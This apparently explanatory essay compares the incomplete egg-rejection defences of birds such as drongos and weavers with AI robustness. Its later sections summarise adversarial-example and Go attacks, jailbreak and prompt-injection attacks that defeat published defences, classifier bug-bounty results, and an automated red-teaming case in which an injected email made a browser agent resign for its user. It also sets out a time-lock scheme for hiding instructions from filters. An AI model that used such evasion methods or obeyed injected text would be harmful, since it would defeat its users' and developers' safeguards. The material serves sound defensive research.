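Suppose there were 16 equally common types of drongo egg, and a drongo rejected every type but her own. A cuckoo's egg would then escape rejection in one nest out of 16, a rejection rate of about 94%. Better copying would not help the cuckoo, because a perfect copy of one type would still be rejected in the other 15 nests. If one type became more common, cuckoos could do better by copying it, but females with rarer eggs would then have an advantage, and the variety would tend to return.

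No single feature reliably distinguishes an African cuckoo's egg from a drongo's, and drongos do not seem to rely on one. The best predictor of rejection was a combined measure of differences in pattern. Some other hosts use a simpler rule that makes them more likely to accept some foreign eggs. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe thrushes that reject eggs browner than their own but are less likely to reject bluer ones.

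Lund and colleagues suggest that the drongo's defence may be so advanced because it has had longer to evolve, in a part of Africa that escaped widespread glaciation. That would support evolutionary lag as an explanation for weaker defences elsewhere. But the African cuckoo is also a specialist, and an arms race between one parasite and one host may produce stronger adaptations in the same amount of time.

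### Weavers on islands without cuckoos

Village weavers also lay signature eggs, which protect them from the diederik cuckoo. People brought weavers to Hispaniola more than 200 years ago and to Mauritius in 1886. Neither island has a parasite that mimics weaver eggs, so biologists can use both to study what happens to a defence when its main purpose disappears.

In *The decline of an adaptation* (1989), Cruz and Wiley tested weavers on Hispaniola and concluded that the birds had largely lost their defence. A new parasite, the shiny cowbird, had reached the island in the early 1970s. Robert and Sorci repeated the tests 16 years after the first study and found that rejection of model cowbird eggs had risen from 13.8% to 89.3%, as described in *Rapid increase of host defence against brood parasites* (1999). If both results were right, the weavers had lost a defence that had drawbacks while they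 didn't need it, then regained it after the cowbird arrived.

Genetic change could hardly have been so fast. Robert and Sorci's model could produce the increase only under the most favourable conditions, such as heavy parasitism and no disadvantage to rejecting eggs. In the simple haploid model, rejecters would also need a large advantage, about 60% in every generation, for the ratio of rejecters to acceptors to grow 52-fold in sixteen years, or about eight weaver generations. That is close to the advantage a reed warbler that rejects cuckoo eggs would have if cuckoos parasitised half of all nests. Lahti saw no cowbird parasitism of weavers during his fieldwork on the island, though others had seen it earlier.

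Lahti ran the same experiment on both islands and in the regions of Africa that their weavers came from. He replaced one egg in each nest with another weaver's egg. The table shows how often the birds rejected local eggs that looked different from their own.

| Population | Diederik cuckoo present | Eggs tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gambia | Yes | 38 | 55% |
| Hispaniola | No | 20 | 15% |
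| South Africa | Yes | 42 | 65% |
| Mauritius | No | 32 | 55% |

Island weavers had kept their ability to recognise foreign eggs, although the Hispaniolan birds at first seemed to have lost most of their defence. On both islands, the weavers' own eggs had lost much of their distinctiveness. Eggs within a clutch had become more varied and those of different females more alike, so a foreign egg stood out less. To allow for this, Lahti took South African eggs to Mauritius and painted some eggs on Hispaniola in colours common in Africa. He also measured how much each foreign egg differed from the most similar egg in the host's clutch. For a given difference, island weavers were as likely to reject the foreign egg as African weavers were.

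The rise in rejection on Hispaniola may also be partly due to differences in the studies' methods. When Lahti selected from his own data the kinds of egg that Cruz and Wiley had used, 15% of the dissimilar eggs had been rejected, almost the same as their figure. When he selected eggs as Robert and Sorci had, 64% had been rejected, close to their 68%. The same birds could therefore look like acceptors or rejecters, depending on how different the test eggs were. But Lahti's comparison used weaver eggs, so it does not directly explain the rise in rejection of cowbird eggs.

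Flexible behaviour may explain some of that rise. In *Egg rejection behavior in a population exposed to parasitism*, Cruz, Prather and colleagues (2008) tested weavers across Hispaniola. The birds rejected 85% of cowbird eggs overall, and the rate was higher in areas where cowbirds were present. The researchers suggest that weavers may adjust their behaviour to the risk, without genetic change in the population.

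The weaver results also put a rough upper limit on how much the ability to reject foreign eggs reduces breeding success. They count against a large reduction but don't rule out a small one. Mauritian weavers had gone about 60 generations without the cuckoo, and Hispaniolan weavers more than 100. If rejecters had lost 10% of their success in each generation, as in the 1996 calculation for reed warblers in unparasitised nests, their share would have fallen from 99% to about 15% on Mauritius and to less than 1% on Hispaniola. With a 1% loss, their share would still have been about 98% on Mauritius and 97% on Hispaniola, and Lahti's experiment could easily have missed so small a change.

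Lahti suggests that recognition may persist because a bird that meets no foreign eggs does not use it, whereas it has to colour its eggs every time it lays. Recognition may also depend on parts of the brain that the bird needs for other tasks. In *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2014) report the same contrast in the red-billed leiothrix, an Asian songbird that people have introduced elsewhere. Without parasites, its egg colours have changed but its rejection behaviour has not.

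### How long a defence can outlast its parasite

In *Relic behaviours, coevolution and the retention versus loss of host defences*, Rothstein (2001) looked for defences that had survived longer. He put obviously foreign eggs in the nests of grey catbirds on Bermuda and loggerhead shrikes in California. Neither population has a brood parasite today. The catbirds' ancestors were cowbird hosts on the North American mainland, while the shrikes probably inherited their defence from Old World relatives that cuckoos parasitised. Both populations ejected nearly 100% of the eggs.

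Rothstein found no present-day reason, such as catbirds or shrikes laying in one another's nests, for these birds to reject eggs. He concluded that rejection can do hosts insignificant harm, which supports evolutionary lag as an explanation for why many cowbird hosts and some cuckoo hosts accept parasitic eggs.

Parrotbills on Taiwan live without cuckoos and reject far fewer foreign eggs than parrotbills in mainland China, from which they have been separate for 2–3 million years. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2015), who compared the two populations in *Deficiency in egg rejection in a host species*, attribute the difference to a loss of the defence on the island.

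Rejection could disappear over such a long period even if its disadvantage were too small to matter to a parasitised host. If a generation lasts two years, the island birds have had at least a million generations. In the haploid model, a disadvantage of only about 0.001% would reduce rejecters from 99% of the population to 1% in that time. Chance could also have a large effect when the disadvantage is this small.

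The type of test egg also affects measured rejection rates. *Model eggs fail to detect egg recognition in host populations* describes plain prinias, small warblers that live without parasites on Taiwan but with them on the mainland. Island prinias accepted 95% of white model eggs, compared with 36% on the mainland. But both populations rejected 71% of real eggs of another prinia, so the island birds had not lost their ability to recognise foreign eggs. A low rejection rate for models may therefore reflect a change in how willing birds are to reject eggs, or in how they respond to artificial ones.

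### What parasites do about a strong defence

Besides improving its mimicry, a parasite can respond to better defences by changing when it lays or by putting more than one egg in a nest. *Nest desertion as an anti-parasitism strategy in hosts* argues that hosts' readiness to desert early in laying has selected for cuckoos that lay later. Ruiz-Raya and Soler note that hosts become less likely to reject foreign eggs as these make up a larger share of the clutch.

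A cuckoo would also benefit from choosing nests where the eggs look like its own. *Differences in the costs and benefits of choosiness* (Zhang, Santema and colleagues, 2023) discusses why cuckoos might do this in some places and not in others. The gain could be large against a host with signatures. If a cuckoo's egg has a 6.3% chance of being accepted in a random drongo nest, the chance that at least one of ten nests would accept it is 48%. To get this benefit, a cuckoo would have to find ten nests at the right stage and judge which eggs match one it has not yet laid.

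If African cuckoos choose nests at random, drongos reject most of their eggs. Lund and colleagues estimate that a female that lays 20 eggs a year has 1.26 accepted and, after losses to predators, raises 0.25 young. A common cuckoo that laid as many would raise 5.4. An African cuckoo that lived for eight or nine years would raise about two young, barely enough to replace herself and a mate even if both survived to breed. The researchers suggest that the species may have evolved to live long and raise few young, or that cuckoos from areas where drongos are less well defended keep replenishing the Zambian population.

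A strong defence does not always drive a specialist parasite away. Drongos are the African cuckoo's only known host, according to Zöttl, Olinger and Hockey in *Dual parasitism of Fork-tailed Drongos by African and Jacobin Cuckoos*. Yet the cuckoo would do better with a host that accepted all its eggs, even if its young survived only a tenth as well as in drongo nests.

The cuckoo finch, another African parasite, may also have switched hosts locally. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* describes a site in Zambia where the finch regularly parasitises two warbler species. No one has found its eggs in 211 nesting records of a third, the rattling cisticola, at the same site. The cisticola is a host elsewhere, and the researchers found evidence that it was once a host at this site too. They could not rule out that cisticolas occasionally removed cuckoo finch eggs before anyone saw them.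 In China, *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos* reports that three buntings strongly reject foreign eggs even though cuckoos now seldom parasitise them, perhaps because they too were more important hosts in the past.

Parasites have difficulty returning to old hosts that keep their defences, as Peer pointed out, but if the hosts lose those defences, the two may go through repeated cycles. Rothstein thinks both patterns occur.

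Host switching also affects surveys of how well hosts defend themselves. A species that defends itself well may lose its parasite and drop off the list of current hosts, while a poorly defended species joins the list when the parasite begins to use it. Current hosts could therefore look poorly defended on average even if most hosts eventually evolve a nearly complete defence.

### Measurements that would settle a disputed case

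The most direct test would compare the number of young that acceptors and rejecters of the same species raise over their lives. This is difficult because the expected differences are small, about 4% for reed warblers that make no recognition errors. Even if parasitism were the only source of variation, researchers would need about 360 nests of each type for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Predators and bad weather would raise that number considerably.

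Researchers can instead measure the parts of the calculation separately. For a host such as the dunnock, these are the main ones:

| Measurement | Result that would favour lag | Result that would favour equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Young raised in the rest of the season by parasitised pairs that keep the egg, remove it or start again | Removing the egg or starting again gives more young | Keeping it gives at least as many |
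| Own eggs that rejecters throw out of clean nests | Too few to cancel the benefit of rejection | Enough to cancel it at the usual parasitism rate |
| Change in the share of inherited rejecters while parasitism stays steady | It rises over generations | It stays the same |
| Movement of birds from places without parasites | Too little to keep acceptance common | Does not matter if local acceptors already do as well as rejecters |

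Removing a cuckoo's egg by hand would show what the host gains from being rid of it, but not what the host risks by removing it. To measure that risk, researchers would need to film birds that reject eggs themselves. They could also show hosts a stuffed cuckoo at nests with no foreign egg and count how many of the hosts' own eggs disappear. This would show how many mistakes the birds make when they are most likely to reject eggs.

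To separate genetic change from flexibility, researchers would need to test the same birds repeatedly and also test their relatives. If daughters resemble their mothers even when raised in other nests, some of the variation is probably inherited. *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection* (2025) shows why one measure of risk is not enough. It found no link between the seasonal risk of parasitism and rejection in azure-winged magpies, one of the species in which rejection had risen over about a decade.

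To compare egg rejection between years, researchers also need to test the same kinds of egg at the same point in the nesting cycle. Otherwise, they could mistake a difference between nesting stages for evolution. Lahti's weavers rejected 51% of foreign eggs after they finished laying but only 32% while still laying, and *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit* (2026) reports that these tits also respond differently during the two periods.

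## Whether the defences of artificial systems have stayed incomplete

Engineers can test a defence more thoroughly than field biologists can, because they can copy a system exactly, attack it thousands of times and give the attacker as much time as they like. These tests measure a system's robustness, the degree to which it keeps behaving correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail.

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that an attacker has altered slightly to make a system misclassify it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to get answers its developer has tried to prevent. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider places in material the model will read, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes.

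Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers have repeatedly published defences against adversarial examples at leading conferences, and that others have then broken them with variants of simple, known attacks. A defence can easily look strong if its developers test it on a fixed set of old attacks. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, is a much harder test.

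### Image classifiers

The main defence for image-recognition programs is adversarial training, in which developers attack the program during training and teach it the right answers for the attacked images. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step attack in 2014, and Aleksander Madry and colleagues used a stronger attack that improves over many steps in 2017.

Training adjusts the classifier, *f*, to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the training images:

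the largest value of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) that any permitted *δ* can produce

- *x* is an image and *y* is its correct label.
- *δ* is the attacker's change to the image. In the usual test, it can change each pixel's value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.
- *L* measures how wrong the classifier's answer is.

Each round of training begins with a search for the change that causes the largest error, and the classifier then adjusts to that change. The search usually takes ten steps, so each round requires about nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

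The standard benchmark, CIFAR-10, consists of small photographs of ten kinds of thing, including cats, ships and trucks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported an adversarially trained classifier that recognised 73.71% of the attacked test images, a record at the time but less than three percentage points above the previous one. It recognised 93.68% of the unaltered images, whereas the best ordinary classifiers recognise nearly all of them. Adversarial training therefore reduces accuracy on unaltered images, much as egg rejection can harm hosts whose nests contain no cuckoo egg.

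To estimate the limit of this approach, the team trained classifiers of many sizes on different amounts and qualities of data, then fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% accuracy on attacked images. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the specialised chips in use in 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times as much computation as their best classifier needed.

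Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the 2,629 attacked images that their classifier got wrong, and judged that 727 of them no longer clearly showed what the label said. Some looked like something else, such as a different animal. We can't expect a classifier to give the original label for such an image, just as we can't expect a host to pick out a cuckoo's egg identical to its own. Without the 727 images, the classifier's score rises to 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people.

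The estimate for people is rough because it comes from three members of the research team and assumes they would have recognised every attacked image that the classifier got right. But even if the estimate is several points too high, the classifier is still much less accurate than people.

The classifier's score may also be too high. It comes from AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks, and a classifier that labels an image correctly under all four might still mislabel it under a fifth. AutoAttack also tests only small changes to pixels, not other kinds of alteration. The problem was still open in 2026, as the title of *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) implies.

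### Go programs

In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues described an artificial opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, in 97% of games. Human amateurs could beat this opponent, but KataGo misjudged positions in which stones formed a ring. KataGo had this weakness even though Go seems an easier place to build a robust system, since the best programs play far better than any person and an attacker can make only legal moves.

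Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had been adding ring positions to its training since December 2022.
- The researchers put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, the program trained against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against the program.
- They also built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, called a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's original design.

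Training worked well against attacks the program had already faced. KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, and the program that went through nine rounds of training could usually beat all the earlier attackers. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program. The results depend on how much the program searches before each move, measured in "visits". KataGo needs only about 64 visits to play better than any person.

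| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
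| Nine rounds | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched more. But each defended program still lost often to at least one new attacker, even with a lot of search. Most of the reliable attacks were variants of the ring. The variants look much alike to a person and are equally easy to counter, but a program that had trained against some of them could still lose to a new one.

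Training an attacker took less computation than training the Go program it beat. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much as its target, and the final attacker in the series used 26%. However, most of a program's computation goes into learning to play Go. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them.

Three reasonable defences failed in the experiment, but this does not show that every defence must fail. The experiment favoured the attackers in one respect, because each trained against a fixed copy of the program, as in the evolving-network simulation when only the actor evolved. A program that kept learning during the attack might do better. Tseng and colleagues also think that training against a much larger variety of attacks could eventually protect a Go program fully.

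### Published defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Their methods used feedback from earlier attempts to improve later ones. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
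|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| A separate filter that flags suspicious text | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| A hidden check that the attacker should not know about | 2 | 95% for one, while the other failed in every case |

Developers trained one model to resist prompt injection, and only 2% of the attacks in a fixed, standard collection succeeded against it, but 96% of adaptive attacks did. Testing the model only on the fixed collection would overstate its defences, just as testing reed warblers only with non-mimetic eggs would overstate theirs, because the birds reject those eggs far more often than mimetic ones.

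Knowing how a defence worked helped attackers but was not always necessary. Automated attacks on one of the hidden checks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. In a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every case.

Filters involve the same trade-off as a host's threshold for rejecting eggs. Many successful prompt injections looked like ordinary messages, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many harmless messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

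The success rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested them on different tasks. They also do not show what resources an ordinary attacker would need, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a large amount of computation to find out whether each defence could fail at all. Most of the 12 defences were single measures from research papers, whereas a company can combine several and change them when it notices an attack.

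### Classifiers that screen conversations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has published detailed results on one such defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes separate models that check what users write and what Claude answers, and are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To train them, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to generate examples from it.

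The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. Someone trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions, so a trick that worked only once would be of limited use.

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a method of getting answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary users' traffic, which made it too strict to use.

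A later, more practical version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic also opened a demonstration version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Users had to pass eight levels, each with a forbidden question. According to The Decoder, they had spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total when the first participant passed every level. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that, of 339 participants, four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

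Further tests showed a more general weakness in the design. Some harmful exchanges looked innocent when a classifier checked only the question or only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore developed classifiers that read the two together. To save computation, their final system first checks every conversation with a probe, a simple calculation on Claude's internal activity. The system then passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier and combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either alone.

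Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computation, compared with the earlier design | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
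| One classifier for questions and answers | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in added computation. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The final system also refuses very little ordinary traffic, though slightly more than the two designs before it.

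The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests, because the counts are so small. At the earlier design's rate, attackers would find about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The tests also used different protected models and, in some cases, different questions and rewards. The number of attacks that got the model to answer all eight questions is better evidence. Attackers found four of these for the earlier design, after an average of 27 hours each, and none for the final system in about 1,736 hours.

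An attacker may also have to accept worse answers. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had got past the earlier design, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. A defence can therefore reduce the harm from a jailbreak it fails to stop. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that others might preserve more of the model's ability.

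All these tests were Anthropic's own, and they covered a narrow range of subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the most successful reports had exploited the way the graders awarded points, so some answers counted as successes would have given little practical help.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Independent testers have also found that some models are becoming harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested more than 30 leading systems by late 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer model. Computer Weekly reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

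AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Its comparison covers only two models, and protection varies a good deal between companies, so the difference between them shows what a developer can achieve but not how quickly models in general are improving.

Protection can vary even within one model. Xander Davies of AISI said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Reed warblers' defences against eggs and chicks are uneven too, but the model's unevenness probably reflects where its developer has spent effort. Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards to investment, not to the models' growing capability. The Go results support this view, because a program that played far better than any person was still easy to exploit.

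Developers have therefore made attacks more time-consuming and, for some subjects, made it harder to find one method that gets the system to answer every question, but they have not removed the underlying weakness. Even the added difficulty may not last long, because these figures measure the time needed to find a jailbreak, and once someone has published one, other people can use it with little effort until the developer blocks it.

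### When no one finds an attack

A successful attack proves that a defence has a weakness, but Nasr and colleagues point out that testing can never show a defence to be robust. The most testers can do is try hard to break it and fail. Ruling out every possible attack of a given kind would require a mathematical guarantee.

A test that finds no weakness can still put a rough limit on how easy one is to find. If people find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant rate per hour of work, and find none in a given number of hours, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about three divided by that number. For the 1,736 hours spent testing Anthropic's final system, the limit is about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. The first complete success in the public challenge took an estimated 3,700 hours of work, which would produce about six universal jailbreaks at that rate. The true rate could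 be far lower, or zero, and the test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

The calculation also assumes that future attackers will be no better than those in the test. Later attackers did better against Anthropic's two-stage system, the one without a probe. No one in the paid programme found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions, but experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a good deal of effort.

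## Which causes of incompleteness apply to artificial systems

*Security* (2014) suggests that many attacks, both on computers and in nature, exploit a victim's built-in reaction to certain signals. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) compares animal mimicry with cyberattacks, whose designers drop methods that fail and adapt those that work. *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making* (2018) draws a mathematical link between simple attacks that make an image classifier fail and the way many weakly binding molecules can interfere with a cell's response to the molecule it should detect.

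These comparisons are about arms races in general, so they do not show which explanations for hosts' incomplete defences also apply to artificial systems. Developers can do several things that evolution cannot.

### Lag when every copy is the same

A better defence may take hundreds of generations to spread through a host population, whereas a developer can deliver one to every user almost at once. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such an update to the company's browser agent, a program that reads web pages and acts on them for its user. OpenAI found a new class of prompt injections in its own tests, trained a model against them and released it to all Atlas users.

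Developers can still lag because they have not yet found a weakness or a way to fix it, much as a host population may lack the variant it needs. *Wild Patterns* (2017) distinguishes a reactive arms race, in which defenders respond to past attacks, from a proactive one, in which they look for attacks in advance. In its example of a reactive race, spammers began to send their messages as images, and defenders then trained classifiers to detect those images.

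Identical copies also help the attacker, because a prompt that deceives one copy will usually work on the others. Drongos would reject far fewer cuckoo eggs if all drongo females laid eggs that looked the same. Using several different models might restore some variety, but attacks on one model often work on others too. Authentication, like the drongo's egg signature, gives each defender its own mark, but it can only confirm who sent a message. It can't stop a language model from following instructions inside that message.

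### What a filter's mistakes cost

Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, and that a filter catches 95% of attacks but wrongly refuses 0.5% of honest requests. Out of 10,000 requests, it stops 0.95 attacks on average and refuses about 50 honest requests. The filter is therefore worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than about 53 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal (50 / 0.95).

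In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are attacks, *c* the share of attacks caught and *f* the share of honest requests refused, the break-even ratio is:

[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (*f* / *c*)

| Attacks among requests | Attacks caught | Honest requests refused | Harm of an attack at break-even, in wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 53 |
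| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 5,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.05% | 5.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.5% | 500 |

The formula has the same structure as the threshold rule for rejecting eggs, so this cause applies to artificial systems almost unchanged. Anthropic's final classifier refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a rate low enough to make a filter worthwhile even against much less harmful attacks. The last row shows the result if adaptive attackers learn to get past a filter nine times in ten.

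The harm from a failed defence varies far more for an AI system than for a bird. A reed warbler can lose only one brood to a cuckoo, whereas an AI system's failure could help someone build a biological weapon or merely produce a rude joke. Wrongly refusing 53 requests does little harm compared with the weapon but a lot compared with the joke. A developer may therefore reasonably defend some subjects lightly, and weak protection there does not show that stronger protection is impossible.

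One filter can also make another less worthwhile, just as egg rejection can make chick rejection less worthwhile. If a second, independent filter with the same error rates checked everything the first let through, it would be worthwhile only if an attack did at least about 1,050 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Developers can reduce this problem by using the second filter only on traffic that the first flags as suspicious, as Anthropic does.

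### Rare attacks and cheap attempts

Ordinary training data contain few attacks, so a model that learns only from them gets little practice at resisting one. In the same way, most reed warblers never meet a cuckoo. But developers can manufacture attacks, and OpenAI trained a language model to do so:

1. The attacking model proposes a prompt injection, such as an email with hidden instructions.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
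3. The attacking model revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary.
4. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, strengthens whatever strategies succeed.

In one case, the attacking model wrote an email that instructed the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. The agent found the email while drafting an out-of-office reply and resigned on the user's behalf. The attacking model has an advantage over real attackers because it sees reasoning that OpenAI hides from outsiders. OpenAI then trained the agent against attacks of this kind. Evolution cannot similarly expose warblers to simulated cuckoos in places where real ones are rare.

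The life-dinner principle applies less well to artificial systems. An attacker has less at stake in each attempt than a cuckoo does, because a failed prompt may waste only a few seconds, while a failed egg means a lost offspring. Attackers' advantage comes from being able to try again easily. If a filter stopped 95% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

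Repeated attempts are only partly independent in practice. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for one model, on which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with one hundred. Retrying helped attackers a great deal, but independent attempts would have reached 99%, so some targets are evidently harder than others.

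### Responses that nobody has tested

In the Game of Presence, a reactor's responses to unused appearances can drift because no actor tests them. Manufactured attacks reduce this problem by putting some of those responses under selection before a real attacker finds them. OpenAI reports that its attacking model found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports.

Training can directly correct a model's responses only to attacks that someone has generated. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different messages of 100 units. A model has to generalise from the tiny share it has seen, as an animal does from the stimuli its ancestors met. KataGo did not generalise well enough from its training, since it lost to new versions of the ring attack.

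Attackers also change their methods in response to each defence. *Metis AI* (2026) describes this as an arms race in which "each defensive patch redirects rather than eliminates adversarial effort." This tendency would not hold for a defence that covered every method an attacker could switch to. Whether such a defence is possible is both a mathematical and a practical question.

### The geometric argument for inherent limits

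Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) that, under certain conditions, every classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples, however its developers train it. Their simplest theorem represents each input as a point on a sphere in *n* dimensions.

Suppose a classifier gives the label "cat" to no more than half of the sphere. In many dimensions, nearly every point on a sphere lies close to any region that covers at least half of it. Nearly every point labelled "cat" must therefore lie close to a point with another label. For a randomly chosen cat, the chance that the classifier either mislabels it or would mislabel some point within a distance *ε* is at least:

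1 − 0.63 × *V* × *e*^(−(*n* − 1)*ε*²/2)

Here *V* measures how tightly cats cluster. It is their highest density divided by the density they would have if spread evenly over the sphere. With *V* = 2 and *ε* = 0.1, which is about 3% of the way to the opposite side, the chance is at least 24% in 101 dimensions and 99.2% in 1,001. But if *V* is above about 240, the formula gives no guarantee in 1,001 dimensions at the same *ε*.

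*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) gives a similar result for a cube, where each pixel has a minimum and maximum value. Vulnerability becomes almost certain as the number of dimensions grows, if the density of the class stays below a fixed limit. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) applies geometric reasoning to a common type of image-recognition network, but one with random connections, which is quite different from a trained classifier.

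Real photographs may not meet the density condition. Most random arrangements of pixels look like static, so pictures of cats probably occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) that a robust classifier can exist if each class is concentrated in its own region and these regions are far enough apart. They also point out that people recognise slightly altered pictures well, though not perfectly.

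Their proof shows that a robust classifier exists for such data but gives no general way to find one. The geometric theorems do not show that the weaknesses of present classifiers are inevitable. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the relevant geometric property from image datasets and concluded that it is not the only reason classifiers are vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues themselves argued that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions.

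### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a different kind of limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, they show how to construct a language model and a set of harmful prompts such that any filter much faster than the model fails to tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

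The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but takes a known amount of computation to solve. In one version, the solver squares a number *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. Someone who knows which two prime numbers multiply to give *n* can take a shortcut. For example, starting from 2 with *n* = 77, ten squarings give 16. A person who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can work out that 2⁴ gives the same answer. When the primes are very large, cryptographers believe there is no comparable shortcut for anyone who does not know them.

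The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the puzzle's answer as the key. The result looks like random digits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts normally makes random choices between words. The attacker uses the digits to make these choices, so the prompt reads like any other.
3. The filter sees an ordinary prompt and does not have time to solve the puzzle.
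4. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and obeys it.

This theorem assumes that the puzzles are hard and that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot inspect the model's internals during use. The theorem does not cover Anthropic's probe, because the probe reads Claude's internal activity. Ball and colleagues also prove that even a filter that runs for longer than the model cannot distinguish some harmful outputs from safe ones, but they construct both the model and the standard of harm for the proof.

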